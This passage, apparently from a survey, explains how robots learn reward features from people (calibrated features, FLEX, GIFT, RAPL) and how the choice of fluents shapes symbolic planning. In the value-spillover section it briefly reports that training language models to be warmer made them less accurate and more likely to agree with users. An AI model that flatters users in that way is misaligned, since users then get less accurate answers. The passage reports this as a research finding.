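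People still have to judge which features matter more when they judge how similar two paths are. Suppose one path is 10 cm higher than a reference path and another is 10 cm closer to the laptop. Someone who worries about the laptop will say the higher path is more like the reference, and someone who worries about height will say the opposite. Some participants struggled to trade off the two features, and some found that their answers changed with the viewing angle. As in the FERL study, the researchers had told participants beforehand which features were relevant, and the researchers acknowledge that this almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to discover.

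### Features whose importance depends on context

Even a perfect measurement of closeness to the laptop is not enough if it matters only when the mug is full. The usual solution is to learn a new reward for each situation or leave a large network to work out the dependence. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, instead learn an adjusted version of each feature, which they call a *calibrated feature*:

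φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

A small neural network gᵢ takes the original feature and the whole state, and returns a calibrated value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these calibrated features. For example, if the closeness of a mug to the laptop is 0.8, the calibrated value might be 0.8 for a full mug and 0 for an empty one. With a weight of −2, the full mug gets a penalty of 1.6 and the empty one gets none. A plain weighted sum could not represent this kind of interaction for open and closed cups.

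The robot learns gᵢ by asking a person about one named feature at a time. It shows her two states and asks which better respects, say, distance from the laptop. She can also answer that they are equal, as she might for an empty mug beside the laptop and an empty mug a metre away. Such answers teach the robot when a feature stops mattering. If she later decides that speed matters more than safety, the robot has to relearn only the weights on the features.

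Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil near a stove. Each task had three features, whose importance could depend on the stove's heat and on the object's weight, fullness or sharpness. The baselines learned a shared representation from the preferences of 10, 25 or 50 simulated people, or from a single preference that weighted the features equally. Every method learned its representation from 100 answers when one feature depended on context, and from 300 when all three did. The researchers then tested each representation on ten new objectives.

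Learning with calibrated features took a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to reach the same accuracy, and did up to 15% better after five to ten questions. These counts cover only the questions for learning a new objective, not the 100 or 300 answers used earlier to calibrate the features. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. When only one did, the researchers assumed that the person knew which one, so all 100 answers could go to that feature, while the baselines had to identify it.

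The method partly failed on the example that motivated it. When the stove was off, the learned feature still depended somewhat on distance from the stove, and something similar happened with the empty cup. The simulated questions used randomly chosen states, which didn't cover some important situations well enough. More carefully chosen questions might fix this.

In a study with 12 people, each participant answered 100 questions about distance from a person and 100 about distance from the stove, while a robot arm carried a utensil. They rated the feature trained on 25 answers above the uncalibrated one, and the feature trained on 50 above that. Training on 100 brought no clear further gain. Their preferences also differed. For distance from a person, six shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five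 each had their own version. A designer who built in the most common preference would have been wrong for about half of the participants.

### When people cannot show or name what they care about

A person who knows that a feature matters may not be able to demonstrate it, yet all of these methods assume that she can express what matters to her if the robot asks in the right way. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) told 12 people that a real robot arm should keep a mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people, and reminded them before each part of the study. The participants then gave extra demonstrations to improve a reward that the robot had learned from earlier, incomplete ones.

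When the robot asked for more demonstrations, the reward got worse by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting people watch the robot act on its current reward before they demonstrated also made it worse, by 0.016. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, people's demonstrations improved the reward by 0.021. The differences are small but statistically significant. The learning algorithm also changed in the third condition, giving extra weight to the named feature on the assumption that people were now attending to it.

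To find the neglected feature, the robot replaces the single reliability β in the Boltzmann model with a separate one for each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations. If it is zero, the person may not care about the feature (wᵢ = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0), and more of the same data cannot distinguish the two. Merker and colleagues use the variation between demonstrations to choose which features the robot asks about. If the person moves a mug past the laptop at 10 cm, 40 cm and 25 cm, they probably weren't controlling that distance, so the robot asks about it. In simulation, restoring good rewards this way took fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. But if a feature stayed constant because nothing in the room moved, it would look controlled, and the robot would not ask about it. The user study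 also did not test whether the robot could detect features the person had not attended to, because the robot always named the right one.

The robot can ask about laptop distance only if it already has a feature for it. If it doesn't, a user could describe the feature in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, in which a language model edits the robot's features after each spoken or typed correction. If the user complains about coffee near her laptop, the model can add a feature for distance from the laptop, generalise it to all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature for distance from a bowl. The model writes the code for the new features, and the robot still learns their weights from demonstrations.

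In a simple navigation task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX achieved 0.99 of the possible reward. A system that could only add features achieved 0.69, and one that asked the language model for a complete new list of features in one step achieved 0.78. Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm through a series of changing scenes. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only system for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences.

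A sentence is much quicker to provide than ten traces, but the language model fills in whatever the sentence leaves out. It does this well for common preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The varied preferences in the *Context Matters* study suggest that such preferences are not rare, even for carrying a utensil. Some features are also hard to describe. The 2022 FERL paper uses the example of comfort, which is so abstract that a person may not know how to teach it. Similarity questions may work better for such features because the person doesn't have to name them.

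No participant in these studies had to come up with a feature. In the FLEX study, people saw the correct path next to the robot's and only had to describe the difference. The participants in *Context Matters* expressed their own preferences, but about features the researchers had picked. The experiments therefore show that people can teach a feature once someone has pointed it out to them. An owner at home would first have to notice that the robot is missing something and work out what it is.

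### Teaching features or collecting more task data

Time spent on traces and similarity questions could go into more demonstrations or preferences instead. Teaching features usually won in experiments that gave the alternatives a fair share of data, but those experiments measured effort in states or answers rather than time. A similarity question means watching three trajectories instead of two, and a trace requires a different kind of care from a demonstration. The experiments also used very little data by the standards of deep learning. Deep inverse reinforcement learning had at most 30 demonstrations, whereas systems without explicit features can need thousands for each task, according to the 2024 review. The results favour teaching features when one person has an hour to spare, but the experiments didn't test datasets as large as the million recordings a company might have.

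In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a general-purpose reward model on more than a million trajectories from different robots, including many failures. The model learns from progress scores for expert recordings and from comparisons between whole trajectories, and using it improved the training of robots on later tasks. With a model like this, people might not need to teach a robot what a successful delivery looks like. But the model would account for this owner's concern about her laptop only if its data reflected preferences like hers.

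Teaching features is more worthwhile if the robot can reuse them. Suppose it takes 100 answers to teach a representation, which then reduces the number needed for each new objective from 50 to 5. Teaching the representation reduces the total number of answers only if the robot learns at least three objectives. Sharing the representation between people spreads the teaching effort further, as the SIRL study suggests. Barreto and his co-authors at Google DeepMind apply the same idea to language models. They learn a set of general reward features from many people's preferences and represent each person as a weighted sum of them, so a new user needs to give only enough answers to fit the weights. The benefit grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed.

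*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots, because each user's labels are too sparse and noisy to support a separate reward model. It trains one encoder on trajectories from all users, freezes it, and fits a reward for each cluster of users on top of it. However, trajectories without labels do not indicate which features the encoder should preserve.

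## Do distances between pretrained embeddings match human preferences?

Researchers have published many neural networks, trained on huge collections of photographs, video clips or sentences, that turn images or text into embeddings. A robot that starts from one of these needs its owner's judgement on only a few cases, because the reward it learns from them extends to nearby points in the latent space. This assumes that the owner wants the robot to treat situations with similar embeddings alike. Her preferences played no part in training the network, so the assumption could easily be false.

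If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how it extends to nearby cases:

|r(s) − r(s′)| = |w·(φ(s) − φ(s′))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

If w has length 1 and two embeddings are 0.1 apart, their rewards can differ by at most 0.1. The robot can make the rewards differ more only with larger weights, and it has no reason to learn larger weights unless its data include similar cases that she judged differently.

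The usual measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here is an invented embedding with only two coordinates, which have clear meanings, unlike those of a real embedding:

| Object | Brush-like shape | Use in art |
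|---|---|---|
| Paintbrush | 4 | 3 |
| Toothbrush | 4 | 0 |
| Molding clay | 0 | 3 |

The similarity of the paintbrush to the toothbrush is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, and its similarity to the clay is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class would therefore choose the toothbrush over the clay. If the network scored both brushes 2 for shape instead of 4, the similarities would be 0.55 and 0.83, and the robot would choose the clay. The encoding determines which objects get a reward similar to the paintbrush's, much as it determined whether the maze agent valued red things or crosses.

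### Inferring what the person is trying to do

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) argues that nearness should depend on the person's purpose. In its example, a robot has seen someone pack a paintbrush and later finds molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The person wants the clay, but an image embedding may favour the scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, and a text embedding may favour the toothbrush, which has a similar name.

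If she were setting aside painting supplies, the paintbrush would belong with watercolours and an easel, and the clay would be irrelevant. A fixed embedding gives the paintbrush and the clay the same similarity for both purposes, though it should be high for one and low for the other. GIFT therefore uses a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, to infer the purpose before comparing objects.

The language model receives the person's demonstrations and other paths through the same scenes, such as the shortest path to the goal. Each path is a list of named quantities over time. For the coffee task, the mug's closeness to the laptop might rise to 0.85 on the shortest path and fall to 0.14 on the person's path. The model proposes three motives, most likely first. The prompt includes an instruction to name kinds of objects, so the model should answer "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics"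 rather than "avoid coffee above laptop".

Next, the model groups the training objects under short questions about what they have in common, such as "is this a fruit?" It then matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role, or labels it a distractor. Because the model's answers vary, the researchers run the matching ten times and keep the most common result.

The robot can now reuse its old reward. Let f be the operation that replaces each new object with its match and leaves positions and joint angles alone. The reward for a new state s′ is then

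r̃(s′) = r(f(s′))

If the robot puts the clay in the bag, it gets the same reward as for putting a paintbrush there. The learned reward does not change, so the robot needs no further training.

The substitution also discards every difference between an object and its match. If the language model matches both clay and a full-size easel to the paintbrush, the robot gets the same reward for putting either one in the backpack. This is the same problem of states with identical representations, but the language model's matches now determine which states become identical.

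### Testing purpose against appearance

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated robot-arm tasks. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing.

| Task | What the person wants | GIFT's gain over the next-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Place a mug | Keep fluids away from water-sensitive objects | 7% |
| Sweep around a spill | Move paper items away from the spill | 7% |
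| Pack a backpack | Pack art supplies, or reading material | 20% |
| Fill a drawer | Store valuables, or electronics | 20% |

The gains are in the share of trajectory pairs for which a method gave the preferred trajectory the higher reward, with ties counting as half. Each scene had 250 pairs, with random objects, layouts, starting points and goals. The alternatives matched objects by the cosine similarity of embeddings of either images or written descriptions, or by asking the same language model without telling it the person's purpose. Every method used the same procedure to swap objects and score the result, so the gains come from better matches.

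Amin and colleagues tested whether the image and text methods would work with a better threshold for deciding when an object was similar enough. They gave the methods the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers for the test objects. The methods still made many mistakes, and a threshold that worked for one kind of confusing object failed on another. In both embeddings, toothbrushes and broomsticks were very similar to paintbrushes, while molding clay and a tablet with a stylus were not. Because the toothbrush ranks above the clay, any threshold low enough to accept the clay also accepts the toothbrush, just as any threshold that accepts 0.6 accepts 0.8 in the small calculation above.

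Without a stated purpose, the language model often misclassified relevant objects as distractors, which suggests that general knowledge about objects is not enough to determine which ones matter for a robot's task.

The researchers also inferred purposes from demonstrations on a real robot arm, then scored trajectories that moved four new objects in each of two tasks. GIFT favoured the clay for the art class and an iPhone for the drawer of valuables. The test is small, but it shows that the first step can work with demonstrations less tidy than a simulator's.

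GIFT still has to choose between purposes that fit the same demonstrations. A packed paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", and the language model picks one using common sense. It may choose too broad or too narrow a category, and GIFT doesn't estimate confidence in the choice or check with the person when the purpose is unclear. The researchers tested the inferred purposes by measuring the cosine similarity between their text embeddings and those of the correct purposes. The inferred purposes scored higher than a generic statement about moving objects, but this is a weak check, because two descriptions can have similar embeddings and still differ on whether to pack the clay.

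The experiments also gave GIFT the names of the objects. A robot in a kitchen would first have to recognise a grey lump as molding clay, and if its vision system misidentified it as a stone, reasoning about art classes would not help. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy descriptions could cause failures they haven't explored.

They also offer a mathematical bound on the error from swapping objects. Let K be the similarity of two states given the inferred purpose, from 0 to 1, and let L limit how fast the reward can change as K falls. For a new trajectory ξ′,

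|r̃(ξ′) − r(ξ′)| ≤ L Σₜ (1 − K(f(s′ₜ), s′ₜ))

This bound offers limited reassurance because it does not include the person's true reward. Its term r(ξ′) is the score the learned reward would have given the unfamiliar trajectory without any swapping, which is the score GIFT is meant to replace. In the experiments, K was also only the language model's yes-or-no decision, so if the model wrongly accepted a toothbrush, K would be 1 and the bound would put the error at zero.

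### Reshaping the embedding with preferences

Another option is to change the embedding until its distances fit the person's preferences. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning). The method takes a network trained on labelled photographs, replaces its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and trains only that new layer.

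The person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. If the order is i, j, k, the method assumes that j is more like i than k is. With d for the distance between two videos in the latent space, the probability of this judgement is

P = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)))

If d(i, j) is 1 and d(i, k) is 3, P is 0.88. If the distances are swapped, P is 0.12, and training adjusts the embedding to raise P. In SIRL, people judge similarity directly, whereas RAPL infers it from their preferences. Under RAPL, two videos that a person likes equally therefore tend to end up close together, even if the difference between them would matter in another task.

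To measure the distance between videos, RAPL uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. Each frame of a video with T frames carries a weight of 1/T. The method moves all the weight from the frames of one video to the frames of the other, and the cost of each move depends on how different the two frames' embeddings are. Suppose each video has two frames, with these costs:

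| | Preferred video, frame 1 | Preferred video, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's video, frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot's video, frame 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Matching the frames in order gives a total of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and matching them crosswise gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, so the best plan keeps them in order. The robot's reward for each frame is minus that frame's share of the total, here −0.05 and −0.10. Its reward is higher when it produces frames like those in a video the person approves of, which is close to the idea behind Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The total reward would be the same if the robot's video ran backwards, so it can't capture a preference about order unless the individual frames reveal their order.

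The reward has no weights of its own to learn, so the person's rankings train only the embedding. This also makes it unusually easy to test the representation in isolation, because the researchers can swap the embedding and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

### What the rankings added

In the main simulation, a robot arm pushed two objects to a goal, and a simulated person preferred it to push them together. A harder version added coloured cubes as distractors and required the arm to push only the rectangular blocks. The researchers trained the embedding on 150 ranked triples, then measured the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over 100 videos. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards always put the moments of a video in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

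| Source of the reward | Pushing together | With distractors | On a different arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Network that predicts the reward directly from rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Embedding from labelled photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Embedding from captioned first-person video | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Embedding from filling in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
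| The same, tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Every method except the direct predictor used the transport reward. With the pretrained embeddings, that reward had almost no relation to what the simulated person wanted. Fine-tuning one of them on images of the task helped only slightly, presumably because pictures of blocks on a table do not show that someone wants the blocks kept together. Robot arms trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as arms trained on the true reward, while none of the alternatives got much above 10%.

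The direct predictor learned from the same 150 rankings, so its failure needs another explanation. Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected each network. They found that the direct predictor relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects, the points of contact and the goal. Doubling the direct predictor's data to 300 rankings improved it, but it remained far behind RAPL.

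RAPL also performed well with fewer rankings. Its success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. These counts exclude ten expert videos, which the transport reward needs for comparison but the direct predictor doesn't. The simulated person made no mistakes, and the policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of images, so only the reward depended on vision.

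The last column of the table shows results for a different robot from the one in the training videos. The researchers trained the reward on videos of a Franka robot arm, then used it to train a Kuka arm without collecting new rankings. The Kuka succeeded about as often as it did with the true reward, but barely ever with the alternatives. In a simpler two-dimensional game, they trained the reward on videos of a short stick pushing objects. A longer stick, which is better suited to the task, then succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short one. The longer stick would probably not have done so well if the reward had depended on how the short stick looked.

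Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, then tried RAPL with real rankings on a real arm. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers collected 20 rankings, trained the embedding on them and used the resulting reward to generate 200 more rankings automatically. They then used these to adjust a policy that already knew how to do the task. The scores below are the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour:

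| Method | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before adjustment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Direct predictor, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct predictor, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 rankings by hand, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL used a fifth of the rankings and did about as well as hand labelling, which matters because 200 rankings for one task take about a day to collect. But with 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so on the cup task the table can't show that RAPL beats either hand labelling or the direct predictor with 60 rankings.

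### When pretraining without preferences is enough

An embedding doesn't necessarily have to learn from preferences, even though the ready-made ones gave poor results. The shared encoder in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* learns to predict how the robot's state will change in the next step, given its current state and action. It trains without preference labels, so mistakes in the labels can't distort it.

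The researchers tested this on simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users that each labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. They scored the final policies from 0 to 1 by how well the policies satisfied each user on average. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network lowered this score from 0.77 to 0.64 for a one-legged hopping robot, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for a running robot.

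Prediction was a suitable training task here because these users cared about qualities such as posture, speed and a regular gait, and a network must track much of this to predict a robot's movement well. The network also received the robot's exact state, with no background or colours to filter out. Training on prediction wouldn't teach the encoder to keep something that had no effect on movement, such as the colour of a block the robot was carrying.

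RAPL also differs in computing its reward directly from distances in the embedding, so any mismatch between those distances and human preferences carries over to the reward. Here, small neural networks on top of the encoder learn which differences to magnify and which to ignore. Even an embedding that contains everything a person cares about can have distances that match her preferences badly, but enough labelled examples can correct this.

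### Which values spread in a language model

Similar questions arise when developers train a language model to follow a particular value and want to know how else its behaviour will change. For example, earlier experiments found that training models to be warmer also made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether similarity between values can be used to predict such side effects before training.

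They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unsolicited moralising. They then trained copies of four open models, each copy on a single value, using either pairs of better and worse responses or only examples of good responses. They analysed the 49 values that had enough data for both methods.

To test each copy on all 66 values, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. Let a be how well the original model followed some value, from 0 to 1, and a′ how well the trained copy followed it. The spillover is

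(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

If a model goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a value it was not trained on, the spillover is 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 1. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the spillover is −0.5.

The cosine similarity between embeddings of two values' written definitions barely predicted the measured spillover between them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The same text embedding predicted spillover substantially better when applied to sample responses that followed or violated each value.

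Similarities based on the model's own *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, gave the best predictions, with correlations of up to 0.45. A value can be represented as a *persona vector*, which is the average of the activations for responses that follow the value minus the average for responses that violate it. Computing these similarities didn't require the actual training data, since the sample responses came from a general recipe.

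Even a perfect measure of similarity could not reach a rank correlation of 1 with spillover, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on A may affect B more than training on B affects A. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 0.89. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that a straight-line fit to the other explains. By this measure, the activations explain about 20% of the variation in spillover, out of a possible 79% or so, and the definitions explain less than 1%.

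Most of the spillover that the activations don't predict is systematic. When the researchers used the same training method on two different models, the spillover in one correlated with the spillover in the other at between 0.87 and 0.94. Measuring the effects of training in an old model would therefore predict its effects in a new one much better than comparing persona vectors would. Perhaps some values are easier to shift than others whatever the model trains on, which similarity between pairs of values would capture poorly.

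The figure of 0.05 may also slightly understate how well written definitions predict effects. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicate values from their list by hand, and similar definitions would be most likely to predict similar effects for those values. They also wrote no conflicts between the two values in any of the 116 pairs with the most similar definitions, although they still measured spillover for those pairs using conflicts with other values.

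The researchers also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models held to their values better when the values' persona vectors were more similar (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' definitions had no statistically significant relationship with how well models held to them.

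These results are correlations, so they don't show whether similar activations cause the spillover. Two values may require similar behaviour in many situations, which would make their activations similar and make training on one improve the other. The RAPL experiments are better evidence that the representation itself matters, because the researchers changed the embedding but kept the form of the reward the same.

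## How does the choice of fluents decide whether a plan can be found?

A robot that has learned exactly what its owner wants still has to find a sequence of actions that achieves it. In symbolic planning, the designer describes the world with fluents and gives each action *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can take it, and *effects*, which are the fluents it makes true or false. "Pick up the mug" might require that the hand is empty and the mug is on the table. Its effects are that the hand holds the mug and is no longer empty. The problem also has a start state, which gives every fluent a value, and a goal, which gives the values some fluents must have at the end. Researchers call this format STRIPS, after a planner that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971.

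### When extra fluents matter

With n true-or-false fluents there are 2ⁿ possible states, so ten fluents give 1,024. Adding 20 irrelevant ones gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

Whether the increase matters depends on the actions. Suppose the extra fluents record which of 20 lamps in the house are on. If the robot has no action that switches a lamp, these fluents never change, and a search from the start reaches at most 1,024 states. If the robot can switch lamps, a naive search may go through all 1.07 billion, most of which differ only in the lighting.

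A planner can often detect that the lamps are irrelevant. It starts with the fluents in the goal, adds those in the preconditions of every action that can change one of them, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. Any fluents not collected this way cannot affect whether a plan exists, so the planner can delete them. If the robot's camera needs the desk lamp to find the mug, that lamp stays and the other 19 go, leaving 2,048 states. But the check keeps every fluent that might help. If the robot could clear any object out of its way, the positions of all the objects stay. The check also requires each lamp to have its own fluent, whereas in an embedding the lighting may affect every coordinate.

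In the office robot example of Boutilier and colleagues, leaving out irrelevant fluents reduces the number of states from 400 to 20 when the goal is that nobody is waiting for coffee. The robot can achieve this only by handing over coffee in the office, and it can get coffee only in the coffee room. The planner therefore needs only the robot's location, whether it has coffee and whether there is a request, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. If the robot must also deliver the mail, the two mail fluents raise the number to 80. The tidiness of the lab matters only if someone wants the lab tidy or the mess gets in the robot's way. Boutilier and colleagues note that in operations research, an analyst often removes irrelevant features by hand. AI planners are meant for users without that expertise, so the software has to find such structure itself.

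### The worst case

Some planning problems have no structure that makes them easier to solve. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no algorithm can solve every instance of one quickly.

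One difficulty is that plans can be extremely long. Suppose the fluents are the digits of a binary number and the actions let the robot add one to it. With n fluents, counting from zero to the highest number takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, which is 1,048,575 for 20 fluents. An algorithm can still decide whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. It checks whether the robot can reach some middle state from the start in half the steps, and then the goal from that state in the other half. It splits each half in the same way. With 30 fluents it needs about 30 levels of splitting, so it stores only about 30 states at a time. But it may have to try every possible middle state at every level, which would take far too long.

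Planning can be hard even when actions are simple. Bylander showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. When every action has one of each, it is at least NP-hard, which also rules out a fast general method on the usual assumptions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) gives partial results on this case. Planning also stays PSPACE-complete when the dependencies between fluents contain no cycles.

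Bylander did find some easy cases, such as when each action changes a single fluent and its preconditions only require fluents to be true. A slightly modified version of the classic block-stacking puzzle fits this description, because a robot can always unstack all the blocks and then build the towers from the table up. Finding the shortest plan can still be hard in this case.

The theorem is about the hardest problems that can be written in this format, and a household robot may never face one. But it does mean that no planner can cope with every description. Planning is easy under certain conditions on the number and kind of preconditions and effects, which depend on the designer's choice of fluents as well as on the world.

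### One puzzle, several descriptions

Saul Amarel demonstrated this in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning About Actions* (1968), using a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If any missionaries are on a bank, the cannibals there must not outnumber them.

The obvious description of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, with three of each, has a fluent for each person's bank and one for the boat's. This gives 2⁷ = 128 states, 68 of them safe. A smaller description records only how many missionaries and cannibals are on the left bank and where the boat is, since it doesn't matter which missionary or which cannibal is where. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, 20 of them safe. The first crossing has 21 possible boatloads under the first description and five under the second. The gap widens quickly with more people.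 With ten of each and a larger boat, the first description has 2,097,152 states and the second has 242.

Amarel then looked at which states are safe. A state is safe if all the missionaries are on the same bank, or if each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Plotted on a grid, the safe states form a Z. He used this pattern to combine single crossings into larger steps, which left very little to search. The puzzle still takes 11 crossings under every description. But each new description required an insight into the puzzle, which Amarel supplied himself.

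### Plans that no movement can carry out

Amarel could discard the missionaries' identities because they don't affect the solution, but discarding a detail that matters causes a different problem. Suppose a mug stands behind other objects on a crowded desk, and the fluents record where everything is but not whether something blocks the arm's path to the mug. The shortest plan is to pick up the mug and put it on the coaster. The symbolic planner passes this plan to a motion planner, which finds no suitable arm movement. No fluent can express why the plan failed, so the symbolic planner can only propose another one.

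Suppose there are ten other objects, each of which the robot can set aside in one way. The planner tries shorter plans first, chooses at random among plans of equal length and never moves an object twice. On average, it finds a workable plan after six or seven attempts if one object is in the way, about 41 if two are, and about 204 if three are. Each failed attempt can require a full search for an arm movement. If picking up the mug had the precondition that nothing blocks it, the first plan would work. A better planner could also identify which object stopped the arm and avoid repeating the mistake, but it would be supplying the missing fluent.

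### Letting the system choose its own fluents

Xie and colleagues wrote their cloth-folding fluents by hand, but a system can also choose its own, which researchers call *predicate invention*. A predicate is a lifted fluent, such as "holding(x)". Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) developed a method that many later systems build on in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*. *Bilevel planning* combines a search over symbolic plans with a search for the movements that carry them out.

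Their robot starts with only the fluents it needs to state its goals. For stacking blocks, these are whether one block is on another and whether a block is on the table. A small grammar generates 200 candidates by comparing a measurement with a threshold, negating a fluent or applying it to all objects. The system adds whichever candidate most improves a score, then repeats this until nothing helps. In one example, block 1 has to go on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, but block 4 is sitting on block 2:

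| Fluents | The planner's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal fluents only | Put 2 on 3, put 1 on 2 | Fails, because the robot has not picked up either block |
| Add "holding" | Pick up 2, put it on 3, pick up 1, put it on 2 | Fails, because 4 is on top of 2 |
| Add "nothing above" | Pick up 4, then pick up 2 | Fails, because the robot can't hold two blocks |
| Add "hand empty" | Pick up 4, put it on the table, then build the tower | Works |

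Ideally, the score would be the time the robot needs to plan with a given set of fluents. Measuring this for every set would take too long, since the robot would have to train several neural networks and search for movements each time. Silver and colleagues therefore estimate the time from demonstrations. For each demonstrated task, they run only the symbolic search. If it proposes a plan of c steps and the demonstration had c* steps, they estimate the probability that the robot could carry out the plan as

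(1 − ε) ε^|c − c*|, with ε = 0.00001

The demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a much shorter plan probably leaves something out. A plan longer than the demonstrations suggests that the planner will take a long time to reach a good one. The estimated effort is the number of states the search created plus 1,000 for each attempt to find movements, or 100,000 if no plan succeeds.

In the blocks example, the demonstration has six steps. The goal fluents alone produce a two-step plan, whose estimated probability of working is about 10⁻²⁰. Unless the planner's later proposals are better, the score is about 100,000. With all the fluents, the planner proposes a six-step plan. If the search created 200 states, the score is about 1,201. A different set of fluents that led to the same plan after the search created 5,000 states would score about 6,000. The probability estimate uses only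 the length of each demonstration, not its actions.

Silver and colleagues tested the method in four simulated robot environments, with more objects and harder goals than in the demonstrations. Each attempt had a limit of ten seconds, and the times are averages over solved tasks:

| Environment | Invented fluents | Fluents written by hand | Goal fluents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks in a line | 98.6%, 0.006 s | 98.4%, 0.045 s | 39.6%, 1.369 s |
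| Stacking blocks | 98.4%, 0.296 s | 98.6%, 0.251 s | 3.2%, 1.235 s |
| Painting | 100%, 0.470 s | 99.6%, 0.464 s | 0% |
| Using tools | 96.8%, 0.457 s | 100%, 0.491 s | 0% |

The planning algorithm is the same in all three columns, so the results are unusually direct evidence that the fluents decide whether it succeeds. In the first environment, the system invented equivalents of both handwritten fluents and added two new ones, "this block is on no target" and "this target is clear". The new fluents kept the planner from moving blocks that were already in place or leaving a block on a target needed for another block.

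The tools environment has physical constraints that the grammar cannot express. When the robot tried only the first symbolic plan there, its success rate fell from 96.8% to 42.8%. Trying more plans therefore made up for much of what the fluents left out.

### Why good predictions are not enough

A more traditional method chooses fluents by how well they predict the effects of actions. Silver and colleagues tested a version that minimised wrong predictions about the demonstrations. It consistently chose good fluents but stopped adding them too early, and it solved far fewer tasks.

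In the blocks environment, the goal fluents and "holding" were enough to predict every demonstrated step. People who demonstrate a task don't try to pick up a block with another on top of it, so a model that doesn't represent this obstacle still predicts their actions correctly. The error appears only when a planner proposes an action that nobody demonstrated. The shortage of fluents is partly due to the lack of failed attempts in the data, which would expose some of these errors.

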